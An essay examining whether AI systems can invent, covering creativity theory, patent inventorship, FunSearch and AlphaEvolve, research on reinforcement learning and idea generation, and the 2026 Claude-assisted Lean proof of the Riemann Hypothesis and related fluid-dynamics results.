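Chollet used to be much more dismissive of language models. In a 2024 interview quoted in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, he said OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years because language models had drawn money and attention away from other approaches.

ARC Prize now calls Astra a "step-function change" in ability. Greg Kamradt, its president, says in OpenAI's launch announcement that the model effectively reached human parity on the benchmark, and praises how efficiently it learns. The foundation still doesn't call the model AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It points out that its games are small, each has a fixed goal, and the same action always has the same effect. It had said at launch that a top score wouldn't prove AGI. Earlier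 in 2026, in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it described the games as the "lowest common denominator" of what real tasks demand, so failing them is more informative than passing them.

When o3 did well in December 2024, Chollet wrote that people would know AGI had arrived when nobody could create tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize says it is now exploring how to test recursive self-improvement and "open-ended innovation". Most people would find either test extremely hard, so the foundation may be running out of on-screen puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI.

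Its games also end too soon for lasting memory to matter. Astra can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, but if it plays again the next day without its notes, it has to work out the same rules again. An inventor who spends years on a battery develops a sense of which ideas will fail, much of which never gets written down. An agent with fixed parameters would have to do the same job from its notes.

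## What separates inventing from generating text

A text generator almost always produces something new. If a model has ten reasonable choices for each of 30 tokens, it can write 10^30 different passages, and people have written almost none of them. Most aren't worth reading, though. An invention has to be new, but it also has to work and to surprise experts.

### The four parts of an invention

Inventing involves choosing a problem, proposing a solution, testing it and recognising its value. People often share these jobs. In 1968 Spencer Silver, a chemist at 3M, was trying to develop a strong adhesive and instead made one so weak that it peeled cleanly off paper. For years he couldn't interest his colleagues in it. In 1974 one of them, Art Fry, whose bookmarks kept falling out of his hymn book, realised that Silver's adhesive would hold them without damaging the page. 3M sold the result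 as the Post-it note.

Silver made and tested the adhesive, while Fry found the problem it solved and saw its value. Both deserve credit, although neither did all four jobs. An AI system could likewise contribute a great deal to an invention while people do the rest.

Today's AI systems mostly propose solutions and test them. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) describes a typical AI task as having five parts: a problem, a way of representing it, a goal, a set of tools and an evaluator. People usually fix all five in advance, and the system searches within them. Suppose a drug works only in patients with a certain gene, but the data doesn't record genes. No search of that data, however good, will find why the drug works only in some patients. Someone has to notice that a variable is missing. This weakness is real, though Yang and colleagues are promoting their own programme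 for building systems that can notice such gaps.

Jedlička argues that the scientist's role can already shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. That leaves people with much less work, but they still choose the problem.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden divided creativity into combining, exploring and transforming. Combining brings together familiar ideas that nobody had connected, as Fry did with a weak glue and a bookmark. Exploring means finding something new within existing rules, such as a new chess opening. Transforming changes the rules to allow ideas they had excluded. One of Boden's examples is August Kekulé, who proposed in 1865 that benzene's carbon atoms form a ring, when chemists were used to thinking of carbon in open chains.

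When people ask language models for new research ideas, the models tend to return to the same fashionable ones, even though they have trained on the literature of every field and ought to be good at combining ideas. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this. They broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring ideas. They then trained one model to score how well a group of ideas fits together in a single paper, and another to score how likely existing researchers are to think of that group. They ranked all 3.35 million possible sets of three ideas, favouring those that fit together well but that existing researchers were unlikely to think of.

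The top 300 were more varied than the 300 that Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same list, and experts rated them about as highly as the best of the models' choices. This suggests that the usual lack of variety comes partly from how people select ideas and can be reduced.

Exploring suits AI best because the rules that define what is allowed often also provide a way to check the results. Transforming is harder to automate because it changes those rules, so a checker based on them can reject a good idea. For example, a program that scored molecules by the rule "carbon forms open chains" would have given Kekulé's benzene ring a score of zero.

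Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI, since a system may find something that it had no record of but that scientists already know. That is a discovery in one sense, but not an invention.

### What patent law asks

Patent examiners use precise tests to decide what counts as an invention. An invention must be novel, so a single earlier publication that describes the same thing can defeat a claim. It must also be non-obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field.

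Two US Supreme Court cases show the difference this makes. Teleflex, a maker of car parts, held a patent on an adjustable pedal combined with an electronic sensor. In 2007 the court ruled that the combination was obvious, because a competent engineer would have had good reason to try it. In 1966, by contrast, the court had upheld Bert Adams's patent on a battery activated by adding water, which combined magnesium and cuprous chloride, both known battery materials. Experts had doubted that the battery would work, and it performed far better than anyone expected. A new combination of familiar parts can therefore be an invention, but only if its success would have surprised people who knew the parts well.

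US law also requires a human inventor. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its earlier advice on AI. *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and follows a 2022 court ruling that only natural persons can be inventors. The person must have conceived the invention, meaning they formed "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", and not just a general goal or a research plan.

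Suppose a chemist asks a model for a coating that resists salt water, and it returns a working formula she would never have thought of. She had only a goal before she read the answer, so it is doubtful that she conceived the coating, but she can't name the model as the inventor either. The patent office presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so the problem might surface only if someone challenged the patent. The guidance acknowledges that AI can "generate ideas", but it settles only who can legally be an inventor, which is a separate question from where the idea came from.

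### Many attempts and a checker

A language model can write many different answers to the same question because it picks each token according to probabilities. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 solves a certain problem. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

With 30,000 attempts, the chance of getting at least one right answer is about 95%. But most of the attempts will still be wrong, and only a checker can identify a right one.

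The checker has to be very reliable. If one attempt in 10,000 is right and the checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000, then 10,000 attempts will produce on average one right answer and about ten wrong ones that passed. An accepted answer picked at random will be wrong about ten times out of eleven. This is why the method works so well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer exactly.

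The Go program AlphaGo showed in 2016 that selection can take a system well beyond imitation. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, it played "move 37", which it estimated a human player would choose about once in 10,000 times. A program that only imitated people would almost never have played this move. AlphaGo chose it because its search of the positions that might follow suggested the move would help it win.

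Selection works even better when the checker can give partial credit. Suppose a solution needs four improvements, and the model has a one-in-ten chance of finding each one per attempt. Guessing all four at once would take 10,000 attempts on average. If the checker can recognise each improvement separately and the system builds on it, the average falls to about 40.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, used this method on a problem in pure mathematics. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2024). A small version of the problem appears in the card game Set, which has 81 cards. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, with three options per feature. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all alike or all different. A player can lay out at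 most 20 cards without a set among them. Mathematicians ask the same question about cards with more features. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496.

The researchers wrote a program that adds cards to a collection one at a time and skips any card that would complete a set. They left one short function for the language model to write, a rule that gives each card a priority and so decides the order. FunSearch then repeated these steps:

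1. It took a few of the better functions from its database and put them in a prompt, sorted by score.
2. The language model wrote a new function that might improve on them.
3. A computer ran the program with the new function, discarded it if it failed and otherwise counted the cards in the collection.
4. The function and its score went into the database.

FunSearch divided its database into separate "islands" that developed independently. It periodically cleared the weaker islands and restarted them with good functions from the others, so that the whole search wouldn't settle on one approach too early. After around a million or more attempts, it found a collection of 512 cards. Mathematicians could see how the collection was built because FunSearch produced a short program as well as the list of cards.

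Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a more general successor that uses the company's Gemini models and can change whole programs. A person gives it instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The language model then "mutates" the better programs, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) puts it, and the evaluator scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only correct, highly ranked programs return to the database, and that the ranking also preserves variety, such as in program length.

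AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks and again inside them takes 7 × 7 = 49. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), 49 remained the record for general number systems until AlphaEvolve found its method, which uses complex numbers.

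Saving one multiplication matters more for large matrices, because a program can apply the method to blocks within blocks. A matrix of 4,096 rows and columns can be divided this way six times, so the program does 48^6 multiplications instead of 49^6, or about 12% fewer.

AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices by improving a program that searches for such methods, rather than writing the method down directly. The evaluator scored each version of the program by how few multiplications its methods needed. A proposed method is correct if it satisfies 4,096 equations, which a computer can check exactly.

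Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) then improved on the result in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They found a change of coordinates that turns AlphaEvolve's method into an equivalent one with ordinary fractions. They mention in a footnote that a similar result had been announced before AlphaEvolve's, although *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* calls AlphaEvolve's method the first. It can be hard to establish that a result is new, even when its correctness can be checked exactly.

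In both projects, people chose the problem and wrote the evaluator, and the system proposed and tested solutions. This is exploring in Boden's sense, and it can be valuable. VentureBeat reports that Google has also used AlphaEvolve in its data centres, chip designs and AI training.

Search becomes much harder when each test is an expensive experiment. Yu and colleagues pair a language model, which proposes candidates, with a statistical model that predicts each candidate's result and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. The system tests candidates that look promising or whose results would be most informative, then updates the predictions. After 200 tests on an antibody design task, its antibodies had 18.2% lower binding energy (lower is better) than those from a language model that only reflected on its earlier results. The predictions can replace many of the tests, but they are least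 reliable for candidates unlike anything tested so far, which may include the most inventive ones.

### Whether a machine can originate anything

The oldest objection to the idea that machines can invent dates from 1843, when the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She still suggested that it might compose elaborate music.

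Turing answered Lovelace in his 1950 paper. He wrote that machines often surprised him because he hadn't worked out what his own instructions would lead to. He also asked how anyone could be sure that their original work hadn't simply grown from what their teachers taught them.

AlphaEvolve is a better reply than either. Engineers at Google DeepMind knew how to order a computer to search for ways to multiply 4×4 matrices, and the search found a method using 48 multiplications that none of them had known. Tracing that result to the program, the training data and some random numbers shows only that the method had causes, as people's ideas presumably do too. Lovelace's objection is more convincing about aims, because the engineers decided that fewer multiplications would be better.

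### Asking the new question

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, used this to criticize the whole field in *The Einstein AI model* (2025). He had been an excellent student and then, to his shock, a mediocre researcher. He could find known answers but struggled to question what he had learned. He thinks developers are building the same kind of student, "yes-men on servers", because they test models on difficult questions with known answers.

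Wolf's main example of a breakthrough is Copernicus proposing that the Earth goes around the Sun when nearly everything he had read put the Earth at the centre. Another is Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier's proposal to edit genes with CRISPR, part of an immune system in bacteria. (Scientists first saw the DNA sequences in the 1980s but worked out their immune function only in the 2000s, though Wolf says it had been known since the 1980s.) He calls move 37 a straight-A student's answer to a question set by the rules of Go. He told Fortune (2025) that a comparable breakthrough would be inventing a game like Go.

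Wolf expected AI to produce admirable proofs soon, so success on a famous problem doesn't refute him. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, that he had found with Claude Fable 5. But another person had suggested the question; the model hadn't chosen it.

Wolf's standard is very high, however. He says that breakthroughs of this kind happen once or twice a year, and Adams's battery wasn't one of them. If inventing required work like Copernicus's, almost no patent holder would count as an inventor. His argument is good evidence that current systems are missing part of what the greatest scientists do, but it gives little reason to think they can't invent.

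It is also easy to get a language model to write "What if everyone is wrong about this?" about any subject, but knowing when the question is worth years of work is difficult. Wolf proposed testing for this by taking a recent discovery that a model hasn't seen and checking whether the model would start asking the right questions.

Artiles and colleagues have run a modest version of such a test. Using only papers from before 2025, they selected fewer than 1% of the possible combinations of ideas. Combinations that appeared in 2025 papers turned up in this selection 35.9 times as often as chance would predict. For strictly new combinations, the figure was at most 3.24 times. Both results are better than chance, but the large drop suggests that continuations of existing work are much easier to predict than new directions. The scores also came from models built for this purpose, not from a chatbot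 that decided by itself which questions to ask.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning gives models new abilities, even in mathematics and code. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with a checker. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original "base" models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

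To see how training can have both effects, suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average single-attempt success rate has risen from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

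Yue and colleagues also read the base models' working on some of the hardest problems to check whether the models had reached the right answers by luck. For most of those problems, the models had produced at least one properly reasoned solution. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model find solutions more reliably but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. If they are right, the training may even harm invention, where a rare successful attempt can be the one that matters.

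However, the paper tested fairly small models and the training methods of early 2025. The same year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* that a small model trained for much longer, on a wider mix of problems, solved some tasks that the base model failed however many times it tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues against Yue and colleagues' conclusion. A curriculum gives a model manageable tasks before harder ones.

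The order could matter because reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. If it first practises on an easier version, or starts from a partial solution, it can succeed sometimes and build on those successes. Yue and colleagues themselves call for longer training and more interaction with an environment. They also found that a model can acquire new ways of reasoning by training on a stronger model's answers.

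I think this result applies to particular training methods and doesn't set a permanent limit. Saying that a solution was "already in" the base model also means little if the model would need a billion attempts to produce it. Training that raises the chance of success to one in a thousand makes the invention possible in practice, even if it adds no new solutions.

### Ideas that lose their appeal

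Research ideas can't be checked quickly, so Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford asked people to judge them. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 49 researchers in language technology each wrote an idea, and a system built on a Claude model produced others on the same topics. Reviewers who didn't know which were which gave the AI ideas an average of 5.6 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.8 for the experts' ideas, but rated the AI ideas slightly lower for feasibility. Only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas the system generated on a topic were distinct.

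In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the team had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Reviewers judged the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and overall quality. The AI's earlier advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

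The reviewers in the first study mistook novel-sounding proposals for good ones, which is easy to do when nobody has tried them. The experts may have dropped ideas they could tell wouldn't work. Si and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer ones may judge feasibility better, but any study that rates only proposals will miss the ones that sound novel but don't work.

### A common source of discoveries and false statements

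*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that a model's ability to discover is connected to its tendency to make things up. The paper starts from a statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited largely to Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. Many one-off sightings are a sign that plenty remains unseen, and the method estimates a 20% chance that the next bird will be a species she hasn't seen.

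In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied this to language models. If a large share of the facts in the training data appear only once, a model whose probabilities match the data must give a similar share of its probability to statements it has never seen. They assume that almost all such statements are false and that the data doesn't indicate which are true. Under these assumptions, the model will sometimes produce falsehoods.

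Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that science does provide clues. Chemists can tell that some untried compounds are more plausible than others. The paper calls these plausible but unsettled statements the frontier. If g is the share of a model's frontier statements that are true, then

discoveries / false statements = g / (1 − g)

If g is 0.25, the model makes three false statements for every discovery. A model could reach a g of 0.9 by making safer guesses, but most of its discoveries would then be small.

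To test the theory, the researchers trained two small open models on chemical formulas from the November 2024 version of a materials database. The models then had to name materials that first appeared in the September 2025 version, given the elements and the desired properties. The researchers varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, from none to all, while keeping the total number of examples the same. The models named more of the new materials correctly as that share increased. The same was true when the models had to propose changes to DNA sequences.

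False statements rose too. The researchers measured both on materials held back from the 2024 version. Variety alone didn't explain the effect, which remained when every training set covered the same number of element combinations. But training on the same examples three or five times removed it. The repetition made the models' probabilities less accurate, which the theory predicts would weaken the link.

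These "discoveries" exactly matched materials that people had already recorded, so none was new to the world. Models also got no credit for different materials that would have met the same requirements. Nobody has shown that the pattern holds for the leading systems. If it does, training a model never to make a doubtful statement may also make it less inventive. False statements matter less when a system has a good checker to discard them, but they are a much bigger problem in medicine, where checking one idea may take years.

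The paper is an example of how researchers now divide work with AI. Uzunoglu and colleagues say they came up with the theory and designed the experiments. Claude and GPT models wrote the experiment code, and Claude Fable 5.1 checked and revised the proofs.

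## Results in mathematics

Language models have had their most famous success in mathematics, where a computer can check a finished proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, rather than a conventional paper.

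Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had said 35 days earlier that the problem needed something beyond current AI and might be solved in 2050. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035.

### What the hypothesis says

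Prime numbers, such as 7 and 13, have no divisors except 1 and themselves. They become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number t, about one number in ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln t for every whole number from 2 to a million predicts roughly 78,630 primes, about 130 more than the true count of 78,498. The Riemann Hypothesis limits how large this error can get.

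In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the primes to the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

For ordinary numbers, this sum is finite only if s is greater than 1. But mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and so form a plane. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all these other points lie on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2.

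Each of those zeros adds a ripple to the count of primes, and zeros farther to the right make ripples that grow faster. If all of them are on the line, the error in the estimated count of primes up to a trillion is at most about 1.1 million. A zero with real part 0.9 would eventually allow errors of around X^0.9 in the count up to X, which is about 63 billion when X is a trillion. Computers had found billions of zeros on the line, but a proof has to cover all of them.

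Alpöge's proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, which concerns relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions. These functions describe, for example, how evenly the primes are spread among the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. Thousands of published results assume the original hypothesis, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, so a proof of it also proves them.

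### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which a theorem works like a specification and a proof is a program that meets it. To prove that two even numbers have an even sum, a user calls the numbers 2k and 2m and gives k + m as half of the sum. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks, using fixed logical rules, that 2k + 2m equals 2(k + m). The user can't skip a step because it seems obvious, so formal proofs are usually much longer than human ones. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, calls the ratio of the two lengths the "de Bruijn factor".

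Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. An author could define "zeta function" wrongly and prove something trivial about it. But Alpöge's final theorem uses a statement of the Riemann Hypothesis that people wrote long before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding that statement to Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that Lean users share.

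A proof can also go wrong if its author leaves a gap with Lean's placeholder "sorry", adds an unproved assumption as an axiom, or includes code that interferes with the checking. The kernel itself might have a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The article also responds to the worry that one computer is checking another's work. Claude is statistical and can produce a plausible mistake, whereas Lean's checker applies its rules literally.

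### What the checkers confirmed

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities said they had "full confidence" in the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed their statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full. It lists four criteria:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
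2. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers accepted the exported proof, which contains nothing that could run and interfere with them.

Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. Those proofs assume standard set theory, which mathematicians rely on anyway.

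The joint statement covers only the original hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also checked the four theorems that state the generalised version. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file, and nanoda, an independently written kernel, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on.

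Although Rubinstein ran these checks on Claude's own proof with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, he published his scripts so that anyone could repeat the work. Andrew Sutherland at MIT got the same result in his own checks.

Another test gives some assurance that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann Hypothesis. Robin's inequality limits how large the sum of a whole number's divisors can be. The divisors of 5,040 add up to 19,344, just over the limit of about 19,237, but the hypothesis is true if and only if every larger number stays within its own limit. Maier reports that volunteers derived Robin's inequality by combining Alpöge's proof with an existing formal link between the two statements. A badly worded version of the hypothesis would be unlikely to lead to the same result.

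### How Alpöge and Claude found it

Anthropic had already reported in August that someone had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had previously proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that to 67.2%. The paper lists Claude as its author and says that Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, while Ralph Furman and Alpöge studied the result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said at the time that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

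The successful attempt took about six weeks. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. He tried several approaches, and on 15 November he and Claude made the breakthrough by combining methods, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). They reached the generalised hypothesis the next day.

Their argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar problem in a simpler setting, counting the solutions of an equation. Stepanov built a polynomial that has every solution as a zero, repeated many times. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each of N solutions is a zero that counts m times, N is at most d/m. For example, if the degree is 1,000 and each solution counts 50 times, the equation has at most 20 solutions.

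Mathematicians detect a polynomial's repeated zeros by differentiating it, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of "theta lifts", each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in their chain plays the role of one repeat. In a note quoted by thezvi, Alpöge says that Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts when dealing with primes up to X. He expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

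Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a 15-step explanation of the proof by Rubinstein. One of its central ideas is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. These two properties conflict. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 2 twenty times is either zero or at least 1,048,576. If other arguments show that it is below a million, it must be zero.

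### Dividing the credit

Alpöge clearly chose the problem, which is one of the four parts of an invention. Hürriyet's *Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyuran Levent Alpöge* reports that the Riemann Hypothesis had been his "holy grail" since childhood and that he told Claude which ideas to focus on.

Credit for the solution is harder to divide. Alpöge says he wanted to combine two quite different ideas and guided Claude to the right setting for this, but Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Hindustan Times takes the note to mean that Alpöge found the chain and Claude worked out its length, while Maier credits Claude with both. The note says that earlier ideas "led us" to the chain, which sounds like a joint discovery. It also says that Claude made tens of contributions as striking as the √X suggestion.

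Alpöge and Claude wrote the Lean code together, and then the checkers and volunteers tested it. Mathematicians had wanted a proof for 167 years, so nobody needed to judge whether one would be worth having. But someone had to decide during those six weeks which unfinished ideas deserved more work, and Alpöge's account suggests that he and Claude both did.

This account comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He announced the proof in the week Anthropic went public, though he says a cynical reading of the timing is false. Anyone can check the Lean code, but it doesn't show who came up with which ideas. Alpöge admits in a footnote that he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". A mathematician who wanted the credit for himself would be unlikely to write that, but it also makes his employer's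 product look good.

A mathematician may have been close to proving the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller* reports that Alessandro Masullo, who has worked on the problem for nearly twelve years, presented a separate proof the same day. According to thezvi, Masullo himself says the 940-page manuscript is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can fix them, Claude may have sped up the proof rather than made it possible.

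### Making the proof readable

Alpöge's note put the written-out version at more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later called it a joke and apologised. He wrote of the code, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

Volunteers started a project to shrink the AI proof's code. They found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of it, as IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports. Most of the rest builds the necessary tools, including established theories that Mathlib didn't yet contain. Automatically removing unused code could cut the total by only about 8%.

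On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version of about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable one of about 300,000. Sernau had expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications and then compressed the result. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. People gave advice and direction, but Claude wrote all the code and documentation. Rubinstein found that six kernels accepted the compact version and that its five theorems were identical to the originals.

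A shorter formal proof is still hard to read, and no mathematician had read this one through when Sernau released it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It reduces the argument to thirteen assumptions stated in classical terms, but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. Root.cz lists two other accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also written with substantial help from AI. By 1 December neither had had a complete independent review, but nobody had documented a serious error in the proof itself.

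Mathematicians are divided over a Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody fully understands. Oxford's James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said the proof checker is far stricter than he is, so he is confident in a proof that passes it, but he still has to study the proof to understand it. Eugenia Cheng doubts that it is mathematics at all, and in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* she compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering.

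Cheng has a point if the purpose of mathematics is human understanding. But an invention can work before anyone understands it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out how it relieves pain. The proof is useful in a similar way, because mathematicians can now use the hypothesis without assuming it is true.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but it hasn't decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. They also allow only people to receive the money. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

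### Navier–Stokes

Alpöge had already been involved in another contest over a Clay prize problem, this one about the Navier–Stokes equations. These equations describe how a fluid's velocity changes under pressure, friction and any outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the solution breaks down after a finite time, for instance because the speed becomes infinite.

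In September 2026 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, published papers proving that some fluid equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. The same day, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", Hindustan Times reports. People also complained that OpenAI had relied on earlier research more than it acknowledged, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*.

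GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified OpenAI's proof, but UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* notes that mathematicians haven't yet confirmed it with the same confidence as the Riemann proof. The dispute makes it hard to tell how much OpenAI's agents invented and how much they took from others.

On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says they used AI heavily and that the proof has a Lean version. They first computed an approximate flow that repeats on smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it.

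Suppose each repeat is half the size of the last, twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time. If the first takes one second, infinitely many repeats take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, and the speed grows without limit within that time.

Tao calls this one of the expected routes to a proof. He says the paper is technically readable but still needs a professional write-up. The same pair had also worked with Matei Coiculescu on a proof about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, and that proof is already readable. The Riemann proof is the least understood of the three.

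### Hundreds of papers, and what counts as new

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Mathematicians remember the event as "The Drop", according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, which counts 706 significant results. OpenAI included Lean proofs with many of the manuscripts and warned that results without them could contain errors.

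A Lean proof settles whether a result is correct, provided someone has checked the statement. People have to read the results that don't have one. At a week per manuscript, one referee would need almost 14 years to read the whole collection. The number 722 is therefore not a count of confirmed discoveries. At least one result was useful very quickly, though, since it is the first entry in Alpöge's timeline.

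Correct results can also turn out to be already known. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Weil deleted the post after Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, called it a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on Bloom's site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers.

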